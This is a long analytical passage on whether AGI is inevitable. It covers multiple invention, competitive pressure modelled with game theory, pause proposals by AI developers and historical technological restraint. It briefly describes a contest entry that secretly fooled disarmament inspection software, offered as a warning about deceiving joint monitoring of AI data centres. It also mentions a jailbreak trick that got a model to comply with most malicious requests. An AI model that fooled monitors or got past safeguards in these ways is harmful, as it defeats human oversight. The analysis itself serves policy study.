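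More promising ideas attract more researchers. Hill and Stein predicted how many citations each protein structure would earn, using only what scientists knew beforehand, and found many more teams working on the structures with higher predictions. The most popular group of proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. If an important idea has a 10 percent chance of discovery each year, there is a 12 percent chance that it remains undiscovered after 20 years. Clancy concludes that the core of human knowledge is fairly secure, while the finer details could easily have developed differently.

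In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter (2025) also found that more than one person often pursued the same invention. He examined about 190 major inventions from 1800 to 1970, taken from Wikipedia's timeline. For 105 of them, more than one person had tried to build the invention or had described a version that could plausibly have worked. For 72, or 38 percent, there was more than one success or near-success. Seven men in four countries independently discovered stainless steel.

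Potter admits that many of his classifications were judgement calls. It is often unclear whether a second inventor had heard of the first, or whether a written description should count as an invention. Julius Lilienfeld, for example, filed a patent in 1926 on an idea close to the transistor, but he almost certainly could not have made one work with the materials of the time. However, inventions with only one known inventor are weak evidence against determinism, because other people often stop trying once somebody succeeds.

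Li, Lin and Wu (2025) argue in *Is Science Inevitable?* that breakthroughs are inevitable under the right intellectual conditions. They searched over 40 million journal articles for papers that displaced an earlier paper they built on, meaning that later authors cited the new paper but not the earlier one. When several papers displaced the same earlier paper, they counted this as a multiple discovery. For example, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church separately reformulated Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems in the 1930s.

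The method finds papers that played the same role, but those papers may not have been independent. In another of the paper's examples, the structure of DNA, Watson and Crick's double helix and Franklin and Gosling's work both displaced an incorrect triple helix in 1953. Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's results, so without her the discovery might have come later. The study is good evidence that breakthroughs cluster around the same problems, but it does not show that they are inevitable.

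Several leading companies have made AGI their central aim. If it is feasible and research continues, one laboratory's refusal to pursue it would probably make little difference to whether it is ever built. General models that work as autonomous agents are already on the market, so whether they will appear is no longer in question.

The same evidence is less reassuring about the alternatives. Clancy thinks the fragile ideas are those whose importance becomes clear only after they are discovered, since few people look for them beforehand. Belova and colleagues' proposed society of specialised models may be such an idea. If a few research groups lost interest, perhaps nobody would build it at scale or learn whether it could have competed with AGI. Potter is less worried, because multiples are common in his list even though it includes discoveries, such as electrical induction, whose importance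 people recognised only later. But he did not count those cases separately, and calls this weak evidence.

Multiple discovery also cannot show what happens when a society tries to stop an invention. Nobody tried to keep Hall or Héroult from making aluminium. Their case shows that an invention can happen without one particular inventor, but losing one inventor is a much smaller obstacle than losing funding or being banned in every large economy.

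### When it appears

Barnett and his co-authors use GPT-4, a language model OpenAI trained in 2022, as an example of how quickly invention follows opportunity. They infer from the revenue of the chipmaker Nvidia that the computing power to train such a model first became available around 2020. The two-year gap is short, but this is one case, and they take the supply of chips and the knowledge of how to use them as given.

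In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, a co-founder of the start-up Workshop Labs, argues that human decisions brought general AI decades closer. Drago recounts that Google published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, although secrecy would have been more profitable. Donors promised a billion dollars to OpenAI, then a non-profit, without expecting a return. OpenAI later released ChatGPT, although most people there did not expect it to succeed.

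The estimate of "decades" is a guess, because nobody can rerun the 2010s without those decisions. Other laboratories might have filled the gap. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026), the architectures that came to dominate machine learning in that decade emerged almost simultaneously from several laboratories. But they emerged after a long dormancy, which suggests that good ideas in AI can also go unused for years.

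Potter has since used Anthropic's model Claude to estimate how early many inventions could have appeared. Most came fairly soon after they were possible, according to Marginal Revolution's summary of the results, *Ideas Behind Their Time* (2026). Powered flight needed a light but powerful engine, which existed by about 1880, so the late 1880s were the earliest realistic date. The Wright brothers flew in 1903. Exceptions include the stethoscope, general anaesthesia and reinforced concrete, which people could have had much earlier. Fortier-Dubois found a far longer delay for the hourglass. Glassblowing is about 2,000 years old, but the earliest evidence of an hourglass is an Italian painting from 1338.

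Historical evidence that inventions arrive "soon" is compatible with a great deal of useful steering, because a delay that is short in the history of a technology can still give governments time to prepare. Fifteen years hardly matters in the history of flight, but a government that had fifteen extra years before AGI could reform its tax system, retrain many of its workers and test ways of controlling autonomous agents.

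The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes a much longer view of timing. His technology completion conjecture (2009), which Sandberg discusses in *Differential Technology Development*, holds that humanity will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide, unless scientific and technological effort effectively stops. Charles Babbage envisioned a mechanical computer in the 1820s, and by 1991 engineers had built most of it, though the workshops of his time could probably have made it.

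The conjecture concerns capabilities, such as flying or curing an infection, rather than particular devices. Sandberg points out that the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, while time and resources are finite, so nobody will ever build some fairly simple ones. An advanced civilisation might also count as having a capability it had never used, if it could acquire that capability when it wished. The conjecture also depends on continued effort, and Sandberg thinks some future technologies may be dangerous enough to justify coordinated action to prevent it from coming true.

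If the conjecture is true, path dependence fades in the very long run, because different routes all lead to the same set of capabilities. But the conjecture would hold whether AGI arrived in 2030 or 2530, and everyone now alive has reason to care about that difference.

Even if people eventually acquire all the same capabilities, the order may not be fixed. Sandberg sees no strong reason why people had to develop long-range sea voyages before vaccines. If vaccines had come first, they could have prevented the massive epidemics that followed Europeans to the Americas. If space rockets had come before nuclear weapons, humanity might have had settlements away from Earth by the time it could destroy itself, and a nuclear war would have been less likely to end the species.

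The first technology to arrive influences the ones that follow by attracting investment, setting technical standards and shaping public attitudes and laws. A society that accepted AGI as inevitable could still want other technologies to come first. Drago gives the example of computer security, where tools for attack need not come before tools for defence. Favouring the defensive tools would be differential technological development, the policy of speeding up protective or beneficial technologies relative to dangerous ones.

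Barnett and his co-authors largely concede the point about timing. They accept that people may be able to delay a transformative technology or regulate its use, and they want to recruit engineers to "accelerate the inevitable". Drago finds this inconsistent and compares it to Marx writing a pamphlet to start a revolution that was supposedly a law of history. The two positions are compatible, because someone can expect an outcome and want it sooner. But if engineers can speed up one technology, they can sometimes make it arrive before another, so the order of invention is less fixed than the essay claims.

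### What form it takes

To show that societies converge on the same solutions, Barnett and his co-authors compare the Aztecs with the Spanish who reached them in 1519, after more than 10,000 years of separation. Both had irrigation, terraced fields, cities on rectangular grids around public squares, dyed cotton clothing, currency and the number zero. They also had a monarch, hereditary nobles, tax officials and a professional army. Spain had borrowed some of these things, including zero, which reached Europe from India through the Arab world, so the comparison is between two hemispheres rather than two societies. It is still better evidence of convergence than simultaneous inventions like Hall's and Héroult's, because those two inventors had learned much the same chemistry.

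The more broadly one describes a technology, the more convergence one finds. Mesopotamia, Egypt, China and Mesoamerica all had writing, but they wrote on clay, papyrus, bamboo and bark paper, as the essay notes. In a passage published by The Living Library, the author likewise regards the microphone, the laser and the transistor as inevitable in roughly the period when they appeared, but not the microphone's circuit, the laser's design or the transistor's materials.

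How inevitable AI seems depends on how broadly it is described. Machines that do mental work were probably coming in some form, but accident played a much larger part in their becoming large language models that a few American and Chinese companies train on text from the internet. The choice between an autonomous agent and a tool falls somewhere in between. History provides no rule for deciding whether that choice is inevitable or accidental, so an analogy with writing or the microphone cannot settle the matter.

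Barnett and his co-authors also appeal to biology, where vertebrates and cephalopods such as octopuses independently evolved the same camera-like eye. Drago replies that people have two eyes and spiders have eight, and that millions of species survive by very different means. Both are right that evolution sometimes produces similar outcomes and sometimes different ones, and the question is again which of these cases AI resembles.

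Scientific communities that lose contact offer a more controlled comparison, because they start from the same knowledge. Clancy describes research by Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018) on the First World War, when scientists on each side had trouble getting the other side's journals. The share of citations going to enemy papers fell by 85 percent. The researchers also compared paper titles and found that the two sides' topics drifted further apart with each year of fighting.

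During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians developed different strengths over several decades. Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician, was stuck on a problem for 20 years and asked everyone in America who might know the answer, then learned that Soviet researchers had worked extensively on such problems. Both sides may still have had the most important results. Clancy notes that American mathematics did not obviously change in quality once the Soviet work became available.

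In *Are Technologies Inevitable?*, Clancy adapts a thought experiment from the biologist Stephen Jay Gould and asks whether people would still end up with railways, computers and social media if human history ran again from the beginning. Clancy gives several reasons to expect large differences. Inventors combine existing technologies, but there are an enormous number of possible combinations, and people explore them haphazardly. A technology that gets an early lead, often by luck, also tends to keep it.

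There are also limits to how much the course of invention can vary. Useful combinations may be rare, many routes lead to the same laws of nature, and inventors can look ahead in a way that evolution cannot. Clancy suspects that major technological paradigms would eventually appear in some form, but that policy can strongly affect their timing, sequence and details. Although this is a judgement and not a measurement, it fits the evidence better than either extreme. It also means that the choice between agents and tools can matter, since a difference that looks like a detail over ten thousand years can decide who has a job this century.

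### How widely people adopt it

The peoples of Mesoamerica knew about the wheel and put it on children's toys, but as Drago points out, they had no carts, wagons or potter's wheels. They had uses for carts. The Maya built raised limestone roads, one of which ran almost perfectly straight for over sixty miles.

The usual explanation for why Mesoamericans did not use the wheel for transport is that they had no animals suitable for pulling a cart. Drago replies that people could have pushed wheelbarrows, and that the Incas, further south, had llamas but used them as pack animals. Perhaps carts drawn by people or llamas were not worth the trouble on steep or rough ground. In that case the most efficient solution depends on local conditions, which makes it harder to predict what any society will adopt. The wheel is evidence for determinism about invention, because Mesoamerica invented it independently,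 but against determinism about adoption.

A determinist might dismiss such cases on the grounds that these societies were not really technological civilisations. Matthijs Maas, in *No True Scotland*, calls this the "no true Scotland" argument and rejects five ways of drawing the line:

- *Monuments, roads and armies.* The argument becomes circular if a society has to own certain technologies to count as a civilisation, and determinists then marvel that all civilisations own them.
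- *Lasting art and architecture.* This favours people who built in stone. In the second century the Kushan put up wooden towers near modern Peshawar that stood at least 400 feet high, but lightning eventually burned them down.
- *Good treatment of people.* Many inventive societies were brutal, and nobody wants to leave their technology out of history.
- *Survival.* States with advanced technology sometimes fell to enemies without it, as happened when the Bronze Age kingdoms collapsed.
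- *Contribution to the industrial revolution.* Maas takes this one most seriously. But historians still disagree about whether coal, population, printing or a culture of improvement was decisive, and each answer makes a different set of earlier technologies relevant.

Maas would consider evidence from all societies and weigh each case on its own terms. It seems right to consider them all, but some will count for much less than others. The economic historian Robert Heilbroner argued that capitalism gives technical change a direction that it lacked in ancient China or Rome, and Maas grants that we can learn more from societies more like our own. Aztec porters had no competitors with carts before 1519, whereas an AI company in 2026 has rivals selling to the same customers. The unused wheel therefore shows that a society can leave a useful technology alone while none of its neighbours uses it,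 but it is weak evidence of what a society does under competition.

Barnett and his co-authors end up defending the same narrower claim. Their essay opens with a claim about technology in general. When they discuss nuclear power and human cloning, which some countries have limited or banned, they narrow it to technologies with no good substitute, and then to those whose advantages are quick and overwhelming. Drago objects that this makes the thesis unfalsifiable, because if people gave up a technology, one can always say its advantages were not decisive.

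Historians could still test the narrower claim by estimating a technology's benefits to potential adopters before looking at whether they adopted it, then checking whether societies ever refused the most valuable technologies. However, the essay offers no such estimates and does not say how quick or how overwhelming an advantage has to be. The essay excludes cloning, for instance, because its benefits would take many decades to arrive. Until someone sets a threshold in advance, almost any refusal can be explained away in the same way.

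Narrowing the claim also removes most of its support, because the telephone, aluminium smelting and the number zero are evidence about technology in general. The narrow claim depends on what happens when people try to refuse something extremely valuable, as governments did with nuclear weapons and strong encryption, and on whether full automation really has such a large advantage over tools. We can't answer these political and economic questions by studying the tech tree.

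Belief in inevitability can affect adoption. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces this belief through more than a century of writing on technology. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal mining to predict that the rate of progress would look like "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge declared an AI-driven transformation inevitable, though he was less sure how it would happen. By 1993 he had added that the desire for a competitive advantage would drive people to build superintelligence before others did.

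Fisher and Severini argue that such confidence rests more on a view of history than on technical knowledge of AI. Bostrom, for example, expects superintelligence, but only as a probability that depends on technological progress continuing and on superintelligence being possible. Fisher and Severini add that a firm belief in transformative AI creates pressure to build it first. If every laboratory expects the others to build AGI whatever it does, holding back looks pointless, so they all build it, and their prediction comes true partly because they believed it.

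Another objection is that history may be a poor guide to what people can do together in future. If deliberate steering becomes as strong as Cotton-Barratt and Douglas expect, people who can plan together might avoid outcomes that early farmers and rival empires could not.

The best reply is that a civilisation able to steer its technology deliberately may be centuries away, if it comes at all, while companies could build AGI within years. But refusing or delaying one paradigm would take much less coordination than planning everything. Only a few companies, in a few countries, can currently train the most capable models, so many fewer parties would have to agree than when every farming village could adopt a new crop. Whether any of them could hold back while the others carried on depends on how much it would lose.

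## Competitive pressure: whether rivals can afford to choose

A country that refuses a useful technology may end up poorer and weaker than rivals that adopt it. This is probably the most common reason for thinking that no society can refuse AGI, and it does not depend on how inventions arise. A parliament could vote to allow only tool AI, but that decision might not last if another powerful country had decided differently.

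### How competition narrows choice

The political scientist Allan Dafoe turned this idea into a theory in 2015 and called it military–economic adaptationism. Dafoe, who now directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, restated the theory in a 2025 interview with the careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours. He agreed with earlier opponents of technological determinism that a technology opens a door without forcing anyone through it, but added that "it's military economic competition that forces us through".

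At first, most groups can ignore a new technology or use it as they like. Then one group uses it in a way that brings more wealth or military power. As that group grows, the others have to adopt the technology too or lose resources to the first group. People make every decision in this process, but it can produce an overall result that none of them wanted.

Dafoe describes several levels of selection. An inventor in a workshop can follow their own ideas, but must compete for money and materials if they want their invention to spread. A society also has to survive its neighbours. In his thesis, Dafoe put the natural environment above even military competition, because a society that defeated every rival could still use up the resources it lived on.

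Competition at the higher levels is hard to see over short periods. Wars are rare in any one decade, so a historian who studies how engineers designed a particular aeroplane finds people arguing about ideas, while an economist who plots two centuries of growth finds steady trends that nobody seems to control. Dafoe thinks both are right at their own scale. He compares them to people studying waves, who can explain ripples on a pond by wind and thrown stones but need the moon to explain the tides.

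Competition can also affect governments in peacetime, because they imagine losing a war and reform in advance. This makes the theory harder to test, since a government that adopts a technology out of fear may look just like one that adopts it out of ambition or admiration for a richer country.

Dafoe therefore looked for a society that had clearly gone against the pressure, and chose Japan. Under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for about 250 years, Japan wanted little contact with the outside world and, in Dafoe's account, let gunmaking die out. In 1853 the American commodore Matthew Perry arrived with steamships, demonstrated his cannon and promised to come back with more ships. Within about fifteen years Japan had a new government, which set out to learn all it could about Western industry. Japan had made a real choice, but it lasted two centuries only because the sea protected the country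 and no stronger power had yet decided to interfere.

On this theory, competition decides the outcome when a technology gives a large advantage, rivals can reach those who refuse it, and enough time passes for the difference to matter. If any of these conditions is missing, local preferences can last a long time. Dafoe also accepts that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era.

Even strong competition affects only the features of a technology that bring wealth or power. An AI company can lose to rivals if its models are less capable, or if its agents wait for a person to approve each step while other companies' agents do not. Rivals gain much less from how its models present their sources, or from whether its home country spends the tax revenue from its profits on schools. The theory therefore predicts a drift towards AGI only if AGI outperforms the alternatives, and it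 leaves many other decisions about AI open.

Japan is a single case, and Dafoe picked it because it was unusually clear. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad tested part of the same idea by tracking the use of twenty important technologies, such as railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries over about 200 years. New technology usually hurts some established industry, which asks the government for protection. Milner and Solstad expected governments to grant these requests when they felt safe and refuse them when they feared falling behind. Stalin expressed that fear in 1931, when he said that the Soviet Union had ten years to make up a gap of 50 or 100: "Either we do it, or we shall go under." Milner and Solstad found that countries adopted technology faster when world power was less concentrated in a few states.

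This is good evidence that rivalry speeds up adoption in general. It is weaker evidence about AI paradigms, because the study measured how fast countries took up railways or telephones, not whether they could have chosen a different form of either. The finding also leaves a large role for domestic politics. Milner and Solstad cite an estimate by economists Comin and Hobijn that the effect of lobbying equals half the observed variation in how technologies spread. A threatened government has more reason to overrule lobbyists, but does not always do so.

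### Two rivals and a choice

Game theory shows why rivals who would all prefer restraint might still fail to achieve it. Suppose two countries, A and B, can each either hold back by allowing only tool AI or race to build AGI. The numbers below are invented, and higher numbers are better for the country that gets them.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
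| A races | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing. Racing is better for A by one point either way, and B is in the same position. So both race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It happens even if neither country is reckless or mistaken and both know that mutual restraint would leave them better off.

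A penalty for racing can change the result. If B holds back, A gains 1 point by racing, so A will hold back too if the expected penalty is more than 1 point. The expected penalty is the size of the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. A 4-point penalty is enough if inspectors detect 30 percent of violations (4 × 0.3 = 1.2), but not if they detect only 20 percent (4 × 0.2 = 0.8). Better inspection can make up for a milder penalty, as long as the penalty is more than 1 point.

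It also matters who imposes the penalty. If an outside authority punishes any country that races, each country does better by holding back, whatever the other does. Between sovereign states, usually only its rival can punish a country for racing, and the rival is unlikely to do so if it is racing too. It is then stable for both to hold back or for both to race, because neither country wants to be the first to switch, and so an agreement to hold back is much easier to keep than to reach.

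If the countries face the same choice repeatedly, the threat of retaliation can deter racing as a penalty would. Suppose they choose every year, and each will hold back until the other races, then race every year after that. A country that breaks the truce gains one point that year and loses one point in every later year. Breaking the truce isn't worth it if there is at least a 50 percent chance each year that the game will continue. But if A believes that whoever builds AGI first will win permanently, A expects no later years in which B could retaliate, and the truce fails.

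Many people who worry about AI think a race would be worse for everyone than this game assumes, for example because two hurried projects might both lose control of what they built. Suppose that both countries get 0 if both race, and that the other payoffs stay the same. If B races, A now does better by holding back, since 1 is more than 0. But if B holds back, A still does better by racing. This is the game of chicken, to which Acemoglu compared two stubborn bargaining agents. In the stable outcomes, one country races and the other gives way, so fear of disaster helps but isn't enough to make both hold back. Each country would like to be the one that races, and it can gain by convincing its rival that it will race whatever happens, for instance by spending so much on data centres that it can no longer afford to stop. If neither country can tell what the other will do, there is also an equilibrium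 in which each races half the time, so both race and end up in disaster in a quarter of cases.

With more players, even high compliance may not be enough. If ten independent actors each keep an agreement with probability 0.95, the chance that all ten keep it is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. To raise that to 95 percent, each would have to be about 99.5 percent reliable. Real actors are not independent, because they watch one another. One violation makes others more likely, while a good record makes everyone more willing to continue. The calculation is too pessimistic for any agreement that can survive a few violations, such as one meant to keep tool AI common in hospitals and schools. It applies best when a single uncontrolled AGI would be a disaster for everyone.

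### Assadi's three conditions

Assadi asks what could prevent competition from deciding humanity's future over the very long run. His main historical example is the spread of farming. The writer Jared Diamond called it the worst mistake in the history of the human race, but Assadi points out that a mistake requires somebody to have chosen it. Competition between groups can also change what people want. If this continues long enough, a later generation might gain the power to choose and then choose something almost nobody wants today.

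Assadi names three conditions that could each prevent such an evolutionary future: a world government, strong coordination between states, and a strong advantage for defence over attack.

A world government could ban a practice that most people disliked, even if it made its users richer or stronger. No state has ever ruled the whole world, though sudden differences in economic growth might allow one to. Assadi notes that the industrial revolution took Britain from about 1 percent of the world economy to about 15 percent. A similar jump could take the United States or China from about 15 percent today to 95 percent. If AGI caused the jump, the resulting world government could choose humanity's future, but it would have gained that power by racing its rivals.

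Participants can coordinate without a government above them. In the 1970s, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots and assigned the spots by lot. Each boat then moved along one spot a day, and the fishers policed the system themselves. Countries have a harder task, because they hide information from one another and cannot bind their future governments. The political scientist Jon Hovi and colleagues suggest that states joining an environmental treaty should pay large deposits in advance and lose them if they break it. Assadi thinks this could work for other agreements. In the game above, a deposit would supply the missing penalty, and nobody would have to collect it after a violation.

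Deposits still require someone to detect violations, and Assadi gives an example of how hard that can be. In 2015 the Underhanded C Contest, which rewards malicious programs that look harmless, asked entrants to write software for nuclear disarmament inspections. The software had to be acceptable to both sides but secretly pass fake warheads as real, so that a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had kept. The winning program altered how many bytes of data it examined, so that a tiny amount of nuclear material was enough to fool it. Rivals building a joint monitoring system for AI data centres would have to worry about the same trick.

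A strong defensive advantage would let a society ignore its competitors. Hunter-gatherers on the remote Andaman Islands kept their way of life for thousands of years after farmers took over the good land on the continents, because nobody could reach them. Nuclear weapons may offer similar protection today. North Korea's economy is about a twentieth the size of South Korea's, but its nuclear weapons and artillery give it far more influence than its economy would suggest. A nuclear power that refused AGI might become relatively poor without risking conquest. That would change if AGI helped a rival build a reliable defence against missiles, and nobody knows whether it would.

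Assadi combines the three conditions into a lower bound on the probability of an evolutionary future, but gives no numbers of his own. As an illustration, suppose someone thinks that

- there is an 80 percent chance that no world government will arise;
- if none does, there is a 60 percent chance that states will not coordinate strongly either;
- if both are missing, there is a 70 percent chance that defence will have no strong advantage.

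The chance that all three conditions are missing is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.336, or about 34 percent. Including a 10 percent chance that humanity goes extinct first, or loses control to AI, reduces this to about 30 percent. Lowering the original figure to 5 percent by changing only the last estimate would require being about 90 percent sure of a strong defensive advantage. Assadi argues that only someone very confident about at least one of the conditions can dismiss the possibility.

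The calculation assumes that an evolutionary future is inevitable if all three conditions are missing. The result is a lower bound because the conditions make choice possible but don't guarantee it. For example, a world government might allow harmful competition or eventually collapse.

The assumption is much more plausible over thousands of years than over decades. Assadi himself observes that countries now keep many practices that seem to put them at a disadvantage, such as restricting nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, which are generally more dangerous. He thinks this freedom may be temporary. Societies today are rich enough to tolerate some inefficiency, and technology changes too fast for competition to weed out every bad practice. Both conditions could end if growth stopped. But a country deciding whether to allow autonomous agents in its courts for the next twenty years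 still has this freedom, and a 34 percent chance of an evolutionary future would be of very little use in judging whether it could refuse without losing out to rivals.

### Leaders and followers in 2026

The pressure on an AI developer depends partly on how quickly others would catch up if it stopped. Anthropic's *2028* (May 2026) cited estimates that the best American systems were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones, but noted that such estimates are uncertain.

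Such estimates can miss stronger models that a company hasn't released widely. Anthropic, for example, at first gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners. Taken at face value, though, the estimates suggest that a leading company that stopped completely could lose its lead within months. That would leave time for more safety tests, but hardly enough for a country to debate whether it wants AGI.

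However, this assumes that the followers would advance just as fast without a leader. They might slow down, because some of them learn from the leader's models by distillation, training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. Developers commonly distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but the terms of service of OpenAI and Anthropic forbid competitors from distilling theirs. Anthropic says that Chinese laboratories have stayed close to the frontier through "large-scale distillation attacks" and loopholes in American export controls on chips, although it also credits their talent.

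Anthropic has an obvious interest in this account, because it competes with the laboratories it accuses and wants tighter export controls. It also lists causes without saying how much of the followers' progress comes from copying.

If followers keep up mainly by distilling the leader's models, a follower that caught up with a paused leader would have nothing better to distill and would slow down, so the leader's pause would partly restrain its rivals too. If distillation is only one factor among several, followers would slow down less. In either case, a three-month gap does not imply that a rival would be three months ahead after the leader paused for six months.

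Forecasts of chip production support the same conclusion. Anthropic cites an analysis of company plans which found that Huawei would produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible* includes a Chinese engineer's reply to an earlier essay by Anthropic's chief executive. The engineer accepted that export controls would delay some breakthroughs, but argued that investment and alternative hardware would overcome the controls in the long run. The engineer compared AI to energy or cloud computing, which no country can keep from the others, and contrasted it with nuclear weapons. More than a year later, Anthropic still described Chinese laboratories as not far behind. This is consistent with the engineer's forecast, but also with Anthropic's complaint that the controls are being evaded.

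### What developers say they cannot do

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the developers' position in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He calls the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argues that if one company didn't build powerful AI, others would do so nearly as fast, and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. He sees no way to persuade those countries to stop, because AI is so valuable and nobody could enforce an agreement.

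Amodei thinks a slight slowdown is possible. Democracies could hold their rivals back for a few years by denying them chips and the machines that make them, then use some of that lead to build AI more carefully. Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. In Dafoe's terms, such a lead would temporarily shield the leading countries from competition, as the sea shielded Japan.

A long lead might also make companies more careful. Anthropic argues that if American and Chinese laboratories were level, they would feel pressure to release models without prudent safety measures, and governments would hesitate to regulate them. Amodei similarly told ChinaTalk that it would be rational for both countries to keep pushing if they were evenly matched. Anthropic cites as evidence that only 3 of 13 top Chinese laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In one American government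 test, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests when the testers used a common trick, compared with 8 percent for American models. This shows that Chinese developers take fewer precautions, but not that a close race is the reason, since American laboratories race one another at least as closely and their models still refused far more often.

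Amodei's claim that others would build AI nearly as fast is strongest for Anthropic's American competitors, which do not need to copy Anthropic to keep up with it. But they are all subject to American law, and a rule that applied to all of them would not put any at a disadvantage against the others. Amodei himself says that a common legal framework could handle the race between companies in democracies. His claim is weaker for Chinese companies if, as Anthropic also maintains, they stay close largely by copying American models and obtaining American chips. Competition may well prevent Anthropic from stopping alone, but that does not mean it prevents the United States from slowing all its companies for a few months.

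Amodei gives a mostly political explanation for why this hasn't happened. He writes that American policymakers have largely rejected even export controls and modest regulation because AI could earn trillions of dollars a year. He calls this "the trap". This obstacle is serious, but it differs from the prisoner's dilemma because a legislature could remove it without any foreign rival's consent.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its model Claude now wrote more than 80 percent of the code that the company adds to its own software, and that the length of the tasks AI can reliably complete was doubling about every four months, down from every seven. The company warned that if AI comes to design its own successors, people might be more likely to lose control of it. By June, it therefore wanted developers to establish a coordinated and verifiable way to slow down or pause, according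 to Arab News' *Anthropic says AI labs need coordinated plan to halt development* (2026). A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai explains that the proposal depends on others joining in because a laboratory that paused alone would fall behind without making the world much safer. The commentary adds that the plan needs leading laboratories in several countries, so it could hardly work without both the United States and China.

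This position is more useful than saying nobody can stop, because it names the conditions under which the company would. Critics doubt that anyone can meet them. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) argues that even perfect detection of violations would not help, because the countries that complied could not enforce a pause on a large and powerful one that refused. In the game above, this means the chance of getting caught is 100 percent but the penalty is zero. The same critics say a working pause would involve worldwide surveillance and control of computing, which many people would not accept in exchange for a pause.

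The objection is right that inspection alone changes nothing, but force is not the only possible penalty. A violator could lose its deposit or its access to chips, and a country that discovered the violation could resume its own work. Resuming work requires no enforcement against anyone. The prospect of it would deter a rival that expected a long contest, but not one that expected to win outright before anyone could respond.

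### What the race is for

The outcome of the game depends on the payoffs, and real governments can only guess at them. They might race for a prize that is smaller than they think, or much more dangerous. Assadi gives the example of the First World War, which the leaders of Germany, Russia and Austria might not have entered if they had understood that it would be a total war rather than a limited one like the Franco-Prussian War of 1870.

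Suppose that racing alone is worth 2.5 points instead of 4, perhaps because the other country catches up within months. Holding back is then the best reply to a rival that holds back, since 3 is more than 2.5, though racing is still the best reply to a rival that races. A country with these payoffs will hold back if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. A hidden risk of losing control of AGI has a similar effect. If the prize is worth 4 but the winner has more than a 25 percent chance of losing control and getting nothing, racing against a restrained rival is worth less than 3 on average. In both cases, each country would hold back if it trusted the other enough to do the same, so the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma.

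People may overrate the prize for winning the AI race. In a paper on AI competition with China, Anthropic says that "race" wrongly suggests a finish line, after which one side has won for good, and expects a continuing contest for advantage. If so, the two countries will face each other repeatedly, and a truce is easiest to maintain under those conditions. Yet Anthropic also describes 2026 in the same paper as a probable "breakaway opportunity" for America and speaks of locking in a lead. A Chinese official who read that might well conclude that China had to hurry. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* noted that the paper appeared during President Trump's visit to China.

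*AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination*, a reply to Amodei, mainly criticises him for ignoring what scholars of international relations call the security dilemma, in which steps that one country takes for its own defence look like aggression to others, who respond in kind. It argues that Amodei makes the race he fears more likely by stressing hostility to China over cooperation. Fisher and Severini's worry about self-fulfilling predictions applies here to governments as well as laboratories. The history of Chinese industrial policy gives Anthropic a partial answer. China launched its Made in China 2025 strategy and a large state fund for chipmaking years before the export controls, so the controls cannot have created its wish for independence, though they may have strengthened it.

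The advantage of being ahead is also real. With access to Mythos Preview, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security flaws in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, its government could have used it to break into critical American infrastructure. Even a lead of a few months could matter a great deal in cybersecurity, but it would matter much less in medicine, where a country can use a drug that its rival discovered.

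A commenter on *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz's reply to Amodei, thought the only possibilities were an international treaty or a race to superintelligence, and wondered what evidence could persuade China to stop. Americans would need persuading too. Suppose A learns that the prize is worth only 2.5, while B still believes it is worth 4. B will race whatever A does, so A's best reply is to race as well, despite what it has learned. Evidence that AGI is less valuable or more dangerous than people think can end the race only if both governments believe it and each has good reason to think the other does.

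## Technological restraint: what past attempts to refuse or redirect achieved

Technological restraint is a decision not to develop or deploy a technology that people could build. Governments and scientists have sometimes held back from weapons and medical techniques that their rivals remained free to use. These cases give some idea of when restraint lasts and what people give up for it.

### Maas's untaken paths

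Maas, who studied AI governance at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, has collected about 160 candidate cases of technological restraint. They include technologies that people delayed, never pursued or abandoned. In some cases one actor decided alone, in others several coordinated, and in others outsiders imposed the decision. Maas subjectively rated how strong the restraint was in each case and how well the case transfers to AGI. He called the list preliminary and said many entries needed much more analysis.

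In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), Maas concludes that people have refused technologies more often than their rational interests would suggest, and often when people at the time thought refusal unlikely. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union gave up "death dust", a radiological weapon. Treaties ended the weather-control programmes of the Vietnam era. Maas recommends that lawyers study restraint as a backup strategy for AI, though he does not infer that it would be easy.

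Many of Maas's cases are not decisions. Weavers did without the flying shuttle for five thousand years before 1733, apparently because nobody thought of it. English investors avoided mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them. He also attributes the decline of early electric cars to buyers who found petrol cars more masculine and better for touring, though the batteries' short range seems at least as good an explanation. These cases are evidence against strict technological determinism, but they offer little evidence about whether a society can deliberately refuse a technology.

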